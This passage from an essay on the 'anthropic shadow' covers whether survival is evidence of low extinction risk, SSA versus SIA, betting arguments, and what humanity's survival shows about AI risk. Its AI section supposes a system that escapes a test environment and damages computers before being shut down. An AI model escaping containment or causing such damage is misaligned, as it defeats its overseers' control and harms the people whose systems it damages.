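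They then allowed for the time a species needs before it can study its own past. If reaching that point requires one lucky step, the bounds change by less than a factor of two, however slow the step usually is. The reason is the same as in Hanson's example of the locks. When extinction is very likely, the few species that take the step in time must take it quickly, so they look back on a short history, unlike our long one.

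The record becomes uninformative only if the step always takes nearly 200,000 years, which Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors find implausible. Thomas argues that the record would be informative even then, because surviving such a long wait is itself evidence of low risk. At an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, only about one species in 500 million would last 200,000 years.

### Taking survival as given, or learning it

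A simpler example isolates the disagreement. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is either 1/2 or 1/10, and you start with even odds. You then survive a year:

P(risk is 1/2) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.36

After ten years, it is:

0.5^10 / (0.5^10 + 0.9^10) ≈ 0.003

Your survival is evidence that the risk was low, because survival was more probable if it was, even though you could not have observed your own death. Someone who believes in the anthropic shadow takes being alive as given from the start. Survival then has a probability of 1 whether the risk is high or low, so the probability that the risk is low stays at 0.5 however many years go by.

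*Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) describes the same choice in an argument about quantum mechanics. The selection effect explains why nobody observes a lifeless world, but not why observers exist at all. The paper states that its argument depends on rejecting the view that our existence never needs explaining.

Thomas also has to choose when Jill's expectations should match the known chance of an eruption. If Jill starts out not knowing who she is, and fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who ever live, then learning that she is Jill favours histories with fewer people, as in the doomsday argument. Her expectations can therefore match the known chance before she learns this or after, but not both. Thomas matches them afterwards, because he thinks ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on what someone would believe in the bizarre state of not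 knowing who they are. This is a reasonable position, but it leaves open the question that divides SSA from SIA.

The importance of that question depends on the number of planets. If Earth is the only planet with life and we ignore future people, SSA and SIA both give 0.36 after one year. Our existence rules out histories in which everyone has died, because they contain nobody in our position, and more of those histories belong to the dangerous hypothesis. Under SSA, this is the allowance that Brewer and colleagues say the prior must already include.

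If a huge number of planets share the same unknown risk, somebody will survive under either hypothesis, and the rules give different answers. The table shows the probability that the yearly risk is 1/2, on the assumption that one person lives on each planet in each year until disaster strikes.

| Rule | At the start | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.003 |
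| SSA, with everyone who ever lives in the class | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.014 |
| SSA, with only people at the same date in the class | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the wide reference class, the probability starts at 0.83 because of the doomsday argument. Each year of survival then favours the lower risk by 9 to 5, as it does under SIA. Only the narrow reference class produces an anthropic shadow.

Critics call that class arbitrary, and it is hard to say what "the same date" would mean on another planet. It might be 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, or 100,000 years after its inhabitants began to speak. But a user of SSA can't easily dismiss the narrow class, because classes like it let SSA avoid the doomsday argument and Adam's confidence in the deer. Anyone who uses such classes to avoid those conclusions, and thinks the universe is big enough, has to take the shadow seriously.

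Jill poses a problem for this position, much as Neal's star-beings did. She can treat Earth's survival as ordinary evidence of low risk. If Jack leaves her out of his reference class, they disagree although they have the same information. If he includes her, a safer Earth means a larger share of the class lives on planets like his, so his survival becomes evidence of safety for him too.

The most alarming claims also require an extraordinarily large universe. Tegmark and Bostrom say our survival does not seem to rule out that the average cosmic neighbourhood is sterilised every 10,000 years. At that rate, about one planet in 10^200,000 would last as long as Earth has. If the universe had fewer planets than that, our existence would be strong evidence against such a rate, even under SSA with the narrow class.

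### Two guns and a losing bet

Critics of the anthropic shadow also test it on decisions. In one example, you are forced to play Russian roulette with one of two guns, chosen at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger, the gun doesn't fire, and you have to play again, with either the same gun or the other one.

Before the game, your chance of surviving both rounds is about 50 per cent if you plan to keep your gun. It falls to about one in 1,000 if you plan to switch, because you are then certain to face the dangerous gun once. Yet if survival is no evidence, you should be indifferent between keeping and switching, and a dollar would be enough to make you switch.

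The mistake costs money even if the player doesn't care about living. In a second game, a coin is equally likely to be fair or to always land on zero, and you die if it lands on one. Before each toss, you state the probability p that it will land on one. A friend then receives 1,000 × [1 − (p − x)²] dollars, where x is the result. After seven zeros, ordinary updating gives a p of 1/258, while someone who believes in the anthropic shadow would still say 1/4. Calculated before the game starts, the believer's policy lowers the friend's expected payout from the eighth toss by about $30.

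Defenders have replied that within such games the information may be useless. If playing was the best choice in the first round, and survival only makes the game look safer, then playing is still the best choice in every later round. But an update can be correct even if it doesn't affect your choices, and it can affect them if you did not choose to play the early rounds, just as humanity did not choose to face asteroids and volcanoes.

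The betting argument is decisive for a person who survives a dangerous year, because a player who picks up a gun already exists and can choose a policy in advance. Nobody could choose a policy for Earth before life began, so the argument is somewhat weaker for a planet that has survived four billion years. It still has force for anyone who wants as many inhabited planets as possible to survive, because survivors everywhere best serve that goal by acting as though survival were evidence of safety.

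Some people defend a weaker version of the shadow, in which survivors on dangerous planets see much the same history as survivors on safe ones. This is true for hazards that always kill everyone, since no survivor's record can contain one. Someone who already knows they have survived will therefore learn little more from the absence of such events. But survival itself can still be evidence, because dangerous planets have fewer survivors. Hazards that sometimes spare people also leave different records on dangerous planets than on safe ones. In the eruption example, survivors would find an eruption in one period out of 11 if the rate was 1/2, and in one out of 101 if it was 1/11.

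### AI incidents and dangers without a past

If an AI system escapes from a test environment, damages some computers and is then shut down, people are still there to investigate, so the anthropic shadow does not hide such incidents. Even under Ćirković and colleagues' formula, if humanity has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each incident, the observed frequency is too low by at most 0.1 per cent.

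The frequency of incidents does not show how deadly they could become. If Q is the probability of surviving one incident, the probability of surviving k of them is Q^k, so surviving them is some evidence that Q is high. If every value of Q is treated as equally likely at the start, then after 20 survived incidents the next has a 1 in 22 chance of being fatal. This calculation assumes that the incidents are alike. If none of the 20 could have killed everyone, surviving them shows almost nothing about an incident that could, and a more capable system may cause incidents of a new kind.

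A stranger argument treats near-misses as a sign of hidden disasters. People first applied it to the Large Hadron Collider. If running the collider would destroy the world, survivors would only see it break down, so repeated breakdowns might suggest that it is deadly. The same reasoning could apply to a powerful AI whose launch keeps failing.

Suppose each launch has a 1 in 10 chance of failing for a reason unrelated to whether the AI is deadly, such as broken equipment, and three in a row fail. The probability of this is 1 in 1,000 whether the AI is deadly or harmless, so the failures are not evidence either way. But once you take your survival as given, three failures are certain if a launch would kill everyone, and still have a probability of 1 in 1,000 if it would not. The equipment failures would then favour the deadly hypothesis by 1,000 to 1.

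This is the inference that went wrong with the two guns. A very long run of failures would be better evidence of a common cause, such as a bad component or a saboteur. Judging how close an AI incident came to disaster requires studying what the system did and what stopped it.

These arguments don't make humanity's long survival reassuring about AI. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors limit their bound to risks that our ancestors also faced, and Tegmark and Bostrom exclude dangers that depend on new technology. If no AI capable of causing extinction has existed yet, humanity would have survived AI so far no matter how dangerous such a system would be.

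Even a few years of living with one would show little about the risk. Three years of survival would rule out only annual risks above 54 per cent, by the ten-to-one standard that limits natural extinction to 1 in 87,000 per year. By the same standard, eighty years with nuclear weapons rule out only annual extinction risks above about 2.8 per cent.

Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the anthropic shadow but thinks that in most plausible cases it shortens Earth's habitable future by a factor of only 10 to 100, which still leaves millions of years. He worries, though, that a sterilising natural catastrophe may be long overdue and that a surprisingly small human action could trigger it. If survival is evidence of safety, there is less reason to think that such a catastrophe is overdue. But the record still covers only conditions that have occurred, so it can't show what would happen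 if people created new ones.

The same limit applies to the long list of failed predictions of doom, which people sometimes hold against warnings about AI. No such list could include a prediction of human extinction that came true, but it can still be evidence. If forecasters had correctly given each of ten independent catastrophes a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving them all. Humanity's survival would therefore be a good reason to distrust those forecasters and their methods, but it would count against a warning about AI only to the extent that the warning relied on the same methods.
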